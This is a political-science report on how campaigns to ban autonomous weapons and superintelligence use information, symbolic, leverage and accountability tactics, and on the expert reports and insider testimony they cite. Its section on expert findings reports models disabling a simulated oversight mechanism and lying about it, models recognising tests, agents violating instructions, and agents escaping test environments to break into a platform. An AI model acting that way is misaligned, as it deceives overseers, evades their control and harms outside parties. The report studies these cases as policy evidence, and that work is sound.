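# Information, symbolic, leverage and accountability politics in campaigns to prohibit dangerous AI

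## The four tactics and the campaigns to prohibit AI

Several international campaigns want governments to forbid certain kinds of artificial intelligence. The oldest opposes autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Some newer campaigns want to stop companies from building superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Others want states to agree on "red lines", AI uses and behaviours that states would forbid in all circumstances. The campaigners cannot pass laws or sign treaties, and they do not run the companies, so they have to influence the people who do.

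Political scientists have a standard vocabulary for how campaign groups work, which comes from *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). In it, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink compared campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women, and sorted the activists' tactics into four types: information, symbolic, leverage and accountability politics. The scheme is older than every campaign against AI, and most of the harms in their cases had already happened when the activists took them up. It is partly an open question how well the scheme applies to a technology that people fear mainly for what it may do later.

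### Advocacy networks

A transnational advocacy network consists of activists, organisations and allies in several countries who share values, exchange information and work on the same issue. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) usually do most of the work, but Keck and Sikkink also include churches, unions, foundations, journalists and sympathetic officials in governments and international bodies. So a diplomat who argues for a treaty on autonomous weapons can belong to the same network as the campaigner who wrote the diplomat's briefing.

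Keck and Sikkink's account of how such networks form became famous as the "boomerang". *From Transnational to Transcalar*, an E-International Relations essay on a 2022 book that revises the theory, describes the steps. When local activists want a change and their own government blocks them, they turn to international NGOs for help. Those NGOs rally foreign governments or international institutions, which then press the activists' government.

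AI campaigns fit this pattern only loosely. An American who wants superintelligence banned can say so in Washington, and no foreign government has obvious leverage over the United States. The autonomous weapons campaign comes closer, since it works through sympathetic states that press opposed ones inside a UN forum. The revisers prefer a wider term, "transcalar" advocacy, for any effort that moves between levels such as the city, the nation and the world to change other actors' policies, whether or not it crosses a border or involves an NGO. They describe a campaign as a set of linked choices about which level to work at, whom to target, whether to work inside existing institutions or protest from outside, and which partners to take, if any. They also predicted more "footloose" campaigns with no clear national base, a description that fits the open letters about AI fairly well.

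### What each tactic consists of

Information politics is the ability to "quickly and credibly generate politically usable information" (the book, quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's 2000 report of a lecture by Sikkink) and to get that information to the people it will influence most. Speed matters because a report that arrives after a vote cannot affect it, and credibility matters because a campaign with no formal authority relies mostly on its record of being right. Information is "usable" if an official can act on it, which usually requires that it identify both a wrong and somebody responsible. Testimony from people who saw or suffered the harm also counts as information.

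Symbolic politics uses names, images, actions, events and stories to make sense of an issue for an audience that is often far away. Activists can do much of this through a single event. Sikkink argued in the same lecture that the international human rights network formed around the 1973 coup in Chile, well before activists had computers, and that new ideas and norms drove it.

Leverage politics means getting a stronger actor to put pressure on a target that the campaign cannot move itself. Keck and Sikkink distinguish two kinds. Material leverage ties the issue to something the target wants or fears losing, such as money, goods, trade, votes or office. Moral leverage relies on the target's wish to be well thought of, and activists apply it by exposing the target's conduct to people whose opinion it values. A government may sympathise with a campaign but still decline to punish another government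 if that would mean giving up some of its own trade. Shaming does not work on a target that no longer cares what onlookers think.

Accountability politics means holding powerful actors to policies or principles they have publicly stated. Because the target has already accepted the principle, the campaign only has to show that the target isn't following it. Soviet dissidents did this with the human rights clauses of the 1975 Helsinki Accords, which the Soviet government had signed.

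Campaigns often combine these tactics. Keck and Sikkink illustrate this with the campaign against the military government that ruled Argentina from 1976 to 1983 and made thousands of its opponents disappear. Human rights groups circulated information about the abuses. The Mothers of the Plaza de Mayo, whose children were among the missing, walked in circles in the main square of Buenos Aires wearing white headscarves, which gave foreigners an image of a crime the government had meant to hide. The network pressed the United States and other governments to cut off military and economic aid, which was material leverage, and tried to get the UN and the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to condemn the regime, which was moral leverage.

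That example does not clearly involve accountability politics. Keck and Sikkink are discussing monitoring there, in which activists gather facts to check conduct against public statements, laws and international standards, and they class it as a variant of information politics. Monitoring is easy to confuse with accountability politics because both concern promises. Comparing a company's safety policy with its practice is monitoring, and accountability politics begins only when the company has to answer for the difference.

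### The campaigns and what they demand

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of NGOs that formed in October 2012 and went public the next year, according to its *About Us*. It wants states to adopt a treaty on weapons that, once a person has activated them, use sensor readings to determine what to hit, where and when. Its *Our policies* describes a treaty that would prohibit weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as those whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit. The treaty would also prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, even under human control. Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, under rules requiring users to understand the weapon and the setting they use it in.

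The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk, organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which is one sentence with a short preamble. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories, more than 134,000 by the institute's count, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably. The sentence does not specify who should impose the prohibition, but in practice its target must be governments, since no company could bind its rivals.

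The Statement's supporters have defined superintelligence in two ways. The preamble, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, concerns AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's own announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), uses "most" instead of "essentially all". A system could meet the second definition some time before the first, so lawmakers would have to choose between them.

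The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers give examples of possible red lines, some for uses of AI, such as giving a system nuclear launch authority, and others for the behaviour of the systems themselves. They endorse no particular red line and leave the choice to talks between scientists and diplomats. Their example for autonomous weapons would forbid killing without meaningful human control and clear human accountability. This is looser than the Stop Killer Robots demand because it would still allow a weapon that targets people under human control.

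PauseAI is a volunteer movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023. It wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and the public has democratic control over them. Its members protest outside AI companies and lobby governments. PauseAI also signed the red lines call.

ControlAI, a London non-profit, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It mostly briefs legislators, at first in Britain, and asks them to take a public position. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

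### Ban, conditional ban, pause and slowdown

People use "ban" for most of these demands, but the demands differ in ways that affect what a target can offer in reply. A ban forbids something indefinitely. For example, the treaty that Stop Killer Robots wants would not expire when sensors improve. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a conditional ban, which would end once stated conditions were met. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said in Hardin's announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

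A pause stops work already under way, and the people asking for it expect the work to resume. In its open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. A slowdown lets the work continue more slowly, for example through longer testing or a limit on how fast developers may add computing power. None of the five campaigns makes a slowdown its main demand, and the institute explicitly denied in its 2025 announcement that it was asking for one. It presented the prohibition as compatible with rapid work on controllable tools for health, energy and education.

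In practice, a pause and a conditional ban differ in what happens if nobody acts. When a six-month pause runs out, developers may start again, whereas under a conditional ban they may not start until somebody shows that the conditions hold. PauseAI's demand is therefore a conditional ban despite the name, since it ends on conditions and has no date. It differs from the Statement mainly in scope, because it would stop the training of the strongest general systems now, while the Statement would stop only the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's 20-year proposal has the form of a very long pause.

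A sceptic can fairly object that a conditional ban becomes permanent if nobody can certify that its conditions have been met. The Statement sets up no body to decide when scientists agree or when there is enough public buy-in. The institute's own use of opinion data suggests how easily people could dispute whether the conditions are met. In the US poll it released with the Statement, 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development and 64% thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety and control. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that, because the other 95% includes anyone who was unsure or who wanted fast development with some regulation.

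### Five stages of influence

Keck and Sikkink distinguish five things that a network can achieve, roughly in the order in which they tend to come:

1. It gets the issue onto the agenda.
2. It changes the positions that states and international organisations state in public.
3. It changes procedures, for instance by securing a regular meeting, a reporting duty or a negotiating body.
4. It changes the target's policy.
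5. It changes the target's behaviour.

They call these "stages" because the earlier ones make the later ones easier. Once a government has taken a public position, activists can hold it to that position. But a campaign can stay at one stage for a long time.

Stop Killer Robots shows where a well-organised campaign can stall. By the campaign's own count, reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), 130 countries support a legally binding instrument, and its director put the number opposed at about a dozen. That is a large success at the second stage. The campaign has also had real success at the third stage, since states have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, however, opposition from the United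 States, Russia and other military powers kept the members from opening treaty negotiations, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The convention works by consensus, so a majority cannot outvote a determined opponent. Delegates instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

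The Swiss presidency of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted. They disagreed partly because they applied different standards. The mandate is a procedural gain, since the experts now have a text to write, but the campaign still hasn't achieved its policy goal of a treaty thirteen years after it went public.

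Counts of supporters also need careful reading. The convention has 128 member states, so a figure of 130 must include countries outside it. JURIST reported the campaign's tally from the conference as 98 states, but that total combines states that support a binding instrument with states that are only open to negotiating one.

The end-2026 deadline in the red lines call looks very ambitious compared with that record. It gave governments about fifteen months to get from an agenda item to an agreed policy with enforcement, on a broader subject than autonomous weapons.

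In her chapter of the 2018 volume *Transnational Advocacy Networks*, edited by Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito, Sikkink describes what she calls the information paradox. Activists who succeed in creating an issue and documenting it can make their own advocacy look ineffective. They bring more abuses to light and raise the standard by which people judge conduct, so the record seems to get worse. An AI campaign that gets more incidents reported could look ineffective for the same reason.

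### When the tactics tend to work

Keck and Sikkink also argue that whether a network succeeds depends on the issue, the network itself and its target.

This kind of campaigning suits two types of issue. The first is bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially when a short, clear causal chain links the harm to whoever is responsible. The second is legal inequality of opportunity, as with slavery or the denial of the vote to women.

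Autonomous weapons meet the bodily-harm condition fairly well. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) says that inaction by states would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". The physical causal chain is short, but responsibility is harder to assign because the weapon's sensors and software determine the exact target after a person has activated it. Campaigners object to this accountability gap, among other things. They avoid this problem in assigning blame by holding states responsible for deploying the weapons or refusing to ban them.

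Superintelligence does not meet the condition well. Everyone is a potential victim, the harm lies in the future, and experts dispute many of the links between a company's training run and a person's death. Hardin's announcement lists lost jobs, liberties and dignity, threats to national security and possible human extinction, rather than one identifiable wrong with a culprit. Extinction is bodily harm on the largest possible scale, but Keck and Sikkink's finding concerned harm that an audience can picture happening to somebody.

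The red lines call covers the whole range. One of its example prohibitions would forbid AI systems from generating child sexual abuse material, a harm with vulnerable victims and a short causal chain. Campaigners could lead with such examples, but governments might then grant the narrow prohibition and consider the matter settled.

Legal inequality is barely an issue in any of the five campaigns. Stop Killer Robots comes closest, with its stated aim of challenging inequalities and oppressions that technology reproduces. The complaint behind the Statement on Superintelligence, that companies are pressing ahead without asking the public, is about consent rather than legal inequality.

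Networks do best when they are dense, with many members, strong ties and reliable exchange of information. Stop Killer Robots has more than 300 member organisations working across over 75 countries. A committee of NGOs leads it, and several of them, including Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada, had already worked together against landmines and cluster munitions. These earlier ties matter if Sikkink is right about how networks begin. In a lecture reported by the Carnegie Endowment, she said that no network she had studied had started solely on the internet, and that trust came first, often from meeting face to face. Signing a statement online does not create such ties, so a list of 134,000 names is weak evidence of density, though it may be useful for other reasons.

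The red lines call has more than 90 signatory organisations from many countries, so there is a network of some sort, but it barely overlaps with the older one around Stop Killer Robots. Neither Stop Killer Robots nor any organisation on its steering committee is among the signatory organisations, although the call includes autonomous weapons as an example. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito treat advocacy as an ecosystem and argue that separate networks can complement each other. They also describe early UN consultations on business and human rights, where supporters of voluntary principles and supporters of a binding treaty spent much of their energy attacking one another's approach when they might have used both. People who want AI regulated and people who want some of it banned could easily do the same.

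The target of a campaign must also be open to leverage or sensitive to the gap between its promises and its practice. The main opponents of treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia, have so far been neither. They are hard to punish materially, and both have said openly that they do not want negotiations now. The US prefers voluntary norms, and Russia contends that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Because they have refused to make a commitment, campaigners cannot accuse them of breaking it. Campaigners are in a better position on nuclear weapons, because the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* can point out that the US and China have both accepted the principle that AI systems should not hold launch authority.

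In theory, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, look like more promising targets. The organisers note that major AI companies acknowledged the need for red lines at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the signatories of their call include OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. Companies also have customers, investors and staff whom a campaign can try to reach.

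This sort of campaigning has become politically harder since 1998. Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito describe a world with more centres of power, in which nationalist leaders attack international networks to discredit the local groups allied with them. An essay in E-International Relations adds that increasingly authoritarian governments have cut off organisations' foreign funding. Both developments make it harder to build a network inside every country where companies develop advanced AI, and a prohibition that left out one of those countries would be weak. However, the essay also reports that international organisations have become more open to civil society groups, which helps a campaign that targets the UN.

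### How to tell which tactic is at work

Almost any document can serve any of the four tactics, so this report identifies the tactic by what the target is responding to, not by the type of document.

Suppose that an open letter asks a science minister to ban the development of superintelligence. The letter cites a study in which an AI model deceived its testers, and its signatories include a prince and a Nobel laureate who works on AI. It also quotes a promise the minister's own government made at a summit to act on serious AI risks. Which of the four tactics the letter represents depends on how the minister's office responds to it.

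| What moves the minister | Tactic |
| --- | --- |
| The study raises the minister's estimate of the danger | Information politics |
| The laureate knows the field, and the minister believes the warning | Information politics |
| The prince gets the letter onto television, and the minister, like the viewers, comes to see AI as a story of recklessness | Symbolic politics |
| The minister dislikes looking careless in front of people the public admires | Leverage politics (moral) |
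| Legislators who back the letter threaten to withhold votes the minister needs | Leverage politics (material) |
| The minister cannot explain why the government has not kept its promise | Accountability politics |

The laureate's signature could belong in three of those rows because it could serve as expert testimony, as a famous name or as a source of embarrassment. Counting signatures therefore does not show how a letter worked.

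Moral leverage and accountability politics are the hardest tactics to tell apart, since both work by embarrassing the target. If the pressure would be just as strong had the target never made the promise, it is moral leverage. Symbolic politics is hard to classify for a different reason: it often influences the public first and the target only later. If television coverage makes the minister fear the next election, the campaign has used a symbol to gain material leverage and should be described as using both tactics.

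The Future of Life Institute's scorecard of AI companies is an example of information politics, because compiling it is a form of monitoring, even though its subject is the companies' promises. In December 2025 the institute reported in its own summary that the companies' safety practices fell short of their public commitments, and that five leading companies had taken part in the scorecard's survey for the first time. Their decision to answer suggests that they mind how outsiders grade them, which would be moral leverage. The scorecard would become accountability politics only if a company changed or defended its practice because of its own earlier words.

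Nobody can directly observe a minister's or an executive's reasons, so the evidence has to come from what they say and do in reply. An official who disputes a study's method is responding to information, and one who insists that a summit promise meant something narrower is responding to the promise. Often the target doesn't reply, and then the tactic can be classified only by the response the campaigners sought. It counts as tried, with no evidence that it worked.

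## Expert assessment reports as evidence for a ban

People who want superintelligence banned depend heavily on scientists' assessments of the danger, because most of the harm they fear has not happened yet. In 2026, three international groups of experts published assessments that campaigners can use as evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people might manage them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) presents the first findings of a panel of 40 experts and covers AI's benefits as well as its risks. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the narrowest of the three, is about chemical weapons. A working group wrote it for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks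 that states comply with the treaty banning those weapons.

None of these experts recommended a ban on AI. Campaigners cite the experts' findings and add the demand for a ban themselves, and an official who dislikes that demand will look for a weak step in the argument from the findings to the ban.

### Who commissions the reports

| | Bengio and colleagues | United Nations panel | OPCW working group |
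| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked for it | Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England | UN General Assembly, by a 2025 resolution | The OPCW's director-general, in July 2024 |
| Who wrote it | More than 30 writers under a chair | 40 members serving in a personal capacity | 15 members from science and industry, with a one-year mandate |
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 | March 2026 |
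| Policy recommendations | None | None: "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" | 16, for the OPCW and its member states |

The Safety Report is a series that began in January 2025, and the blog intltechventures (2025) lists a shorter update from that October on capabilities and their implications for risk. The UN Panel also plans to publish in instalments, with short thematic briefs and, according to a United Nations (2026) press release, a first comprehensive report in 2027.

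A government that asked for a report can't easily dismiss it as propaganda, but it hasn't necessarily accepted the findings. Twenty-nine countries, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated someone to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, nominated nobody. The nominees gave only technical feedback, and governments did not approve the text line by line, the way they do with the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports. Campaigners therefore can't tell a minister that the minister's government agreed to a finding, as accountability politics would require. The Report also makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), which names the country's nominee.

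The OPCW group could make recommendations, and eight of its 16 concern the organisation's own adoption of AI, for example to process states' declarations and train inspectors. None of them would prohibit an AI system. The ban that the OPCW enforces covers chemical weapons rather than AI, and its experts treated AI partly as a new way to violate the treaty and partly as a new tool for enforcing it.

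Campaigners sometimes help create the expert bodies they later cite. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) say that their organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed an international panel on AI to a UN advisory body. They add that the advisory body's report then helped bring about the Scientific Panel. This is the group's account of its own influence. Marc Rotenberg, who leads the center, also signed the red lines call.

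### Choosing the authors and the evidence

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs the Safety Report. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The government nominees, senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society then comment on a combined draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The industry reviewers of the 2026 edition came from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the main developers could dispute claims before publication.

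Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Two of the Panel's members come from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. Both co-chairs signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, as did at least five of the Safety Report's senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

An opponent can fairly ask whether people who want prohibitions should be assessing the evidence for them. The text of the Safety Report offers some reassurance. Bengio signed a call that warns of "unprecedented dangers", yet the report he chaired describes current systems as unable to cause a loss of control and includes the views of experts who find this scenario implausible. The overlap between the call's signatories and the report's contributors still makes it easy for a hostile official to allege bias by comparing the two lists of names.

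All three groups mostly assessed other people's evidence. Bengio and colleagues used material published before December 2025, which consisted of laboratory studies, modelling and theory for risks that future systems may bring. The OPCW group heard 26 presentations, half of them from invited experts, and limited its assessment to the near term. Much of the best evidence about frontier models stays inside the companies that develop them. The United Nations panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, which is one reason campaigners value employees' accounts and company report cards.

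### What the experts found

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This would require systems to have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. On the evidence available at the end of 2025, they concluded that systems lacked the ability. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, failed at long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers.

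Researchers had seen early signs, however. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested. Safe behaviour in a test, or misbehaviour in a contrived one, is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use.

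Five months later, the United Nations Panel put the problem more bluntly. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, that there is no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of agents violating instructions is accumulating. These findings are compatible with the Safety Report's, because the Panel was describing a missing safeguard, while the Safety Report was describing an ability that systems lack. The Panel's findings are much more useful to campaigners, though, because the case against building a system follows more readily from the fact that nobody can promise it is safe than from the fact that systems do not yet have a particular ability.

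The evidence on misuse is firmer. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, but that it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. It is hard to assess how much practical obstacles still hold novices back. The OPCW group warned that AI could reduce the time and expertise needed to design toxic chemicals. It did not assess loss of control, which was outside the six technical areas in its terms of reference.

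Expert evidence supports bans on particular uses of AI better than it supports a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners for the wider ban have to rely on the evidence that experts disagree about most.

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their testing environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN Panel documented the incident that September in a brief on AI agents, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

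The brief is closer to ideal campaign information than either of the long reports. It concerns a real event for which a named company was responsible, and it came out as the General Assembly opened, days before the Security Council discussed frontier AI. It also makes the Safety Report's account of what agents can do look dated. Campaigners should be careful about calling the incident a loss of control, because under the strict definition it counts only if regaining control was impossible or extremely costly.

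### How the experts word disagreement

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about loss of control. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different assumptions about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. They do not estimate in this discussion how many experts hold each view, so campaigners for a ban and their opponents can both quote it accurately.

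The UN Panel handled disagreement with a disclaimer that its text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. This let 40 people from very different countries publish together, but readers can't tell from it who dissented or about what. The OPCW group avoided much of the argument by leaving out "speculative or long-term technological possibilities".

Wording also affects what the experts seem to advise about timing. Both general reports describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI develops faster than evidence about its risks. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. The United Nations panel's summary mentions only the danger that it may be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists. Neither group recommends anything, but an official who read only the panel's summary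 would be more inclined to act now.

### How a finding becomes a demand

Keck and Sikkink observed that campaign information has to be reliable for people to believe it and dramatic for people to notice it, and that these aims can conflict. The UN Panel's launch on 1 July 2026 is a good example. In a news report, Le Poidevin quoted Bengio as saying that, given growing evidence of deceptive behaviour, science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. Within days, the UN's own news service published a stronger version in Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*, with a timeline in which the Panel itself warned, in June, that AI could "cause catastrophic harm".

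That retelling presented a co-chair's remark as the Panel's finding and turned an admission of ignorance into a prediction of what AI could do. The new version has some basis, since the Panel did write that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But it is easier to attack, because a sceptic can ask how likely the catastrophe is and the Panel gave no number. To rebut Bengio's original sentence, a sceptic would have to produce the guarantee he said was missing.

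UN Secretary-General António Guterres handled the conflict better by speaking for himself. In his launch remarks, he told governments "Do not wait" and added that "we can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026). The Panel's rule against prescribing policy does not bind him, so he could make the demand while the experts stayed neutral. By saying "Do not wait", he also answered in advance any official who might want to postpone a decision until the comprehensive 2027 report.

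The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also have to turn findings into a demand, as their published FAQ shows. They write that the 2026 Safety Report "has recognized red lines as an emerging governance concept". Bengio and colleagues list "red lines or prohibitions" in an alphabetical table of nine example methods for reducing risk, and say that their discussion of such methods is descriptive. Their entry defines red lines as boundaries expressed as capabilities, impacts or types of use, and mentions that the concept appears in public statements and regulation. It does not call the concept emerging, and it ends by noting problems with consensus and enforceability.

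The source therefore supports the weak claim that red lines are a known approach. It doesn't support reading "recognized" as "approved", and the organisers leave out the limitations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a technical workshop, matches their wording more closely, since it describes risk thresholds and red lines as an "emerging area". But this support is partly circular, because the paper cites the Global Call as one of the efforts that make up the area.

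The organisers' other claim is about autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to copy itself and spread across the internet without help. Citing a 2024 paper from Google DeepMind, they write that experts forecast this ability "as early as late 2025, with the median forecast landing in 2027". They present these dates as the result of "recent safety evaluations", but evaluations measure what current models can do, and the dates are forecasts about later ones. Even if the paper reports exactly these dates, it can only show what forecasters expected in 2024. A median of 2027 also means that about half of the forecasts were for 2027 or later.

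Later evidence gives the claim mixed support. The early date passed without a clear demonstration. Bengio and colleagues described one laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights, but they found that models could not reliably pass obstacles such as identity checks. They also found that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so 2027 is not an absurd guess. In their section on loss of control, they give no date and describe the timing as uncertain. The forecast can be a reason to prepare, but it does not establish a deadline for governments, and the organisers use it as one in an answer headed "Why 2026?".

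The organisers also slightly overstate the OPCW's work. They write that the OPCW "has begun developing a list of possible misuse risks" that could form the basis of red lines. The OPCW group recommended that the organisation develop a list, and offered a few candidate entries. The list would contain signs to help authorities notice misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries on chemistry platforms. These signs could help enforce a red line, but somebody would still have to decide what an AI system must never do.

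### Whether evidence of risk justifies a ban

Even if an official accepts every finding in all three reports, those findings alone don't justify a ban. Someone would also have to show that prohibition reduces the danger more than testing, licensing or access controls would, and that states could enforce it.

AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines on autonomous AI research would work. One participant, who used to work at a frontier developer, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters of red lines saw a problem in specifying them. A limit precise enough to test, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the actual danger. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but it is hard to measure.

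In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on an OECD website, supporters of the call reply that fines, liability and even criminal penalties cannot deter an irreversible loss of human control. They say developers should therefore have to prove beforehand that a system will not cross a red line, just as a nuclear plant operator must demonstrate a very low probability of failure before starting the plant. Under that rule, uncertainty would count against the developer, and campaigners would no longer need to show that a disaster is likely.

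This argument works well against relying on penalties after the harm is done. It is weaker against licensing or compulsory testing, which also come before the harm, and requiring proof before deployment is itself a form of licensing.

The reply also commits campaigners to more than they usually say publicly. It concedes that many developers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line. If states applied the rule strictly, they might have to keep many existing products off the market until somebody invented a more verifiable kind of AI. The reply accepts this, arguing that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs and not on what developers can manage. This position is defensible but hard to reconcile with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, whose organisers present red lines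 as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree.

Scientific reports cannot settle who should carry the burden of proof, because that depends on how much risk people should have to bear for AI's benefits. At present the companies largely decide. Bengio and colleagues note that no established mechanism exists to check a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release. If campaigners argued only from expert reports, they would be asking governments to move this decision from companies to scientists, and the public would still have no say. Few countries could check the scientists' work, since the United Nations panel found that most, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The Statement on Superintelligence partly avoids this problem by requiring public buy-in as well as scientific consensus.

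Some arguments for prohibition don't depend on a forecast. In 2021 the UN human rights office recommended that states expressly ban AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. Hickok and colleagues describe its report as a foundational resource for groups that want red lines. The office could openly recommend a ban because its job is to defend rights, and it only had to show that an application conflicts with the law. This kind of argument works much better against mass surveillance, which people can examine today, than against superintelligence.

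The organisers of the Global Call have suggested that the UN Panel publish a brief on which red lines are technically clear and verifiable. The Panel could probably do this without breaking its rule against prescribing policy if it covered only what testers can measure and left governments to decide which red lines to set.

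## Testimony from employees of AI companies

Outside experts mostly see what AI developers choose to show them, while the developers' employees see much more, including unreleased models. In 2026 more than a thousand of these employees warned publicly about the pace of their industry, and a few endorsed a legal ban on superintelligence.

Campaigners use warnings from employees of AI companies as testimony, which Keck and Sikkink count as a kind of information. They argue that a campaign needs individual stories as well as statistics, because statistics show how large a problem is but rarely move people to demand a new policy. Witnesses in human rights campaigns are usually victims, but superintelligence has no victims yet, so its opponents look for witnesses among the people trying to build it.

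Employees of AI companies can help a campaign in ways that an academic usually can't. They may know unpublished facts, such as the result of a failed safety test. Their warnings may also be what lawyers call statements against interest, which courts tend to believe because people seldom invent remarks that will harm them. And journalists can write about a named person who gave up a well-paid job much more easily than about a report by 40 experts.

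### Four ways of speaking out

Journalists often call any employee who speaks out a whistleblower, as in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). People use the word for at least four acts, some more useful to a campaign than others.

| Act | What outsiders learn | What the employee risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosing a hidden fact | Something new about the company, which they may be able to check | Dismissal, a lawsuit, loss of shares |
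| Resigning with a warning | That someone with inside knowledge thought the danger was worth a job | Salary and any shares not yet earned |
| Signing a petition while employed | How many staff accept a particular form of words | Little if the employer supports the petition, more if it doesn't |
| Endorsing a bill | That an employee wants a specific legal remedy | A conflict with an employer that the bill would restrict |

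An employee who endorses a bill to prohibit superintelligence has clearly asked for a ban. Other employees may want one too, but campaigners can't assume they do.

### OpenAI's exit terms and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Staff who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, refused to sign.

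Piper then published company documents containing the terms, and within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares. This is one of the clearest cases of an AI company changing its conduct after insiders disclosed a hidden fact. However, OpenAI could dispute little in the face of the documents, and correcting the wrong required it to give up far less than abandoning research on superintelligence would.

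The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that stop staff from criticising them over risk, to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. Their boldest request was that companies should not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mainly cover illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the employees were legal.

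### The Pacing the Frontier petition

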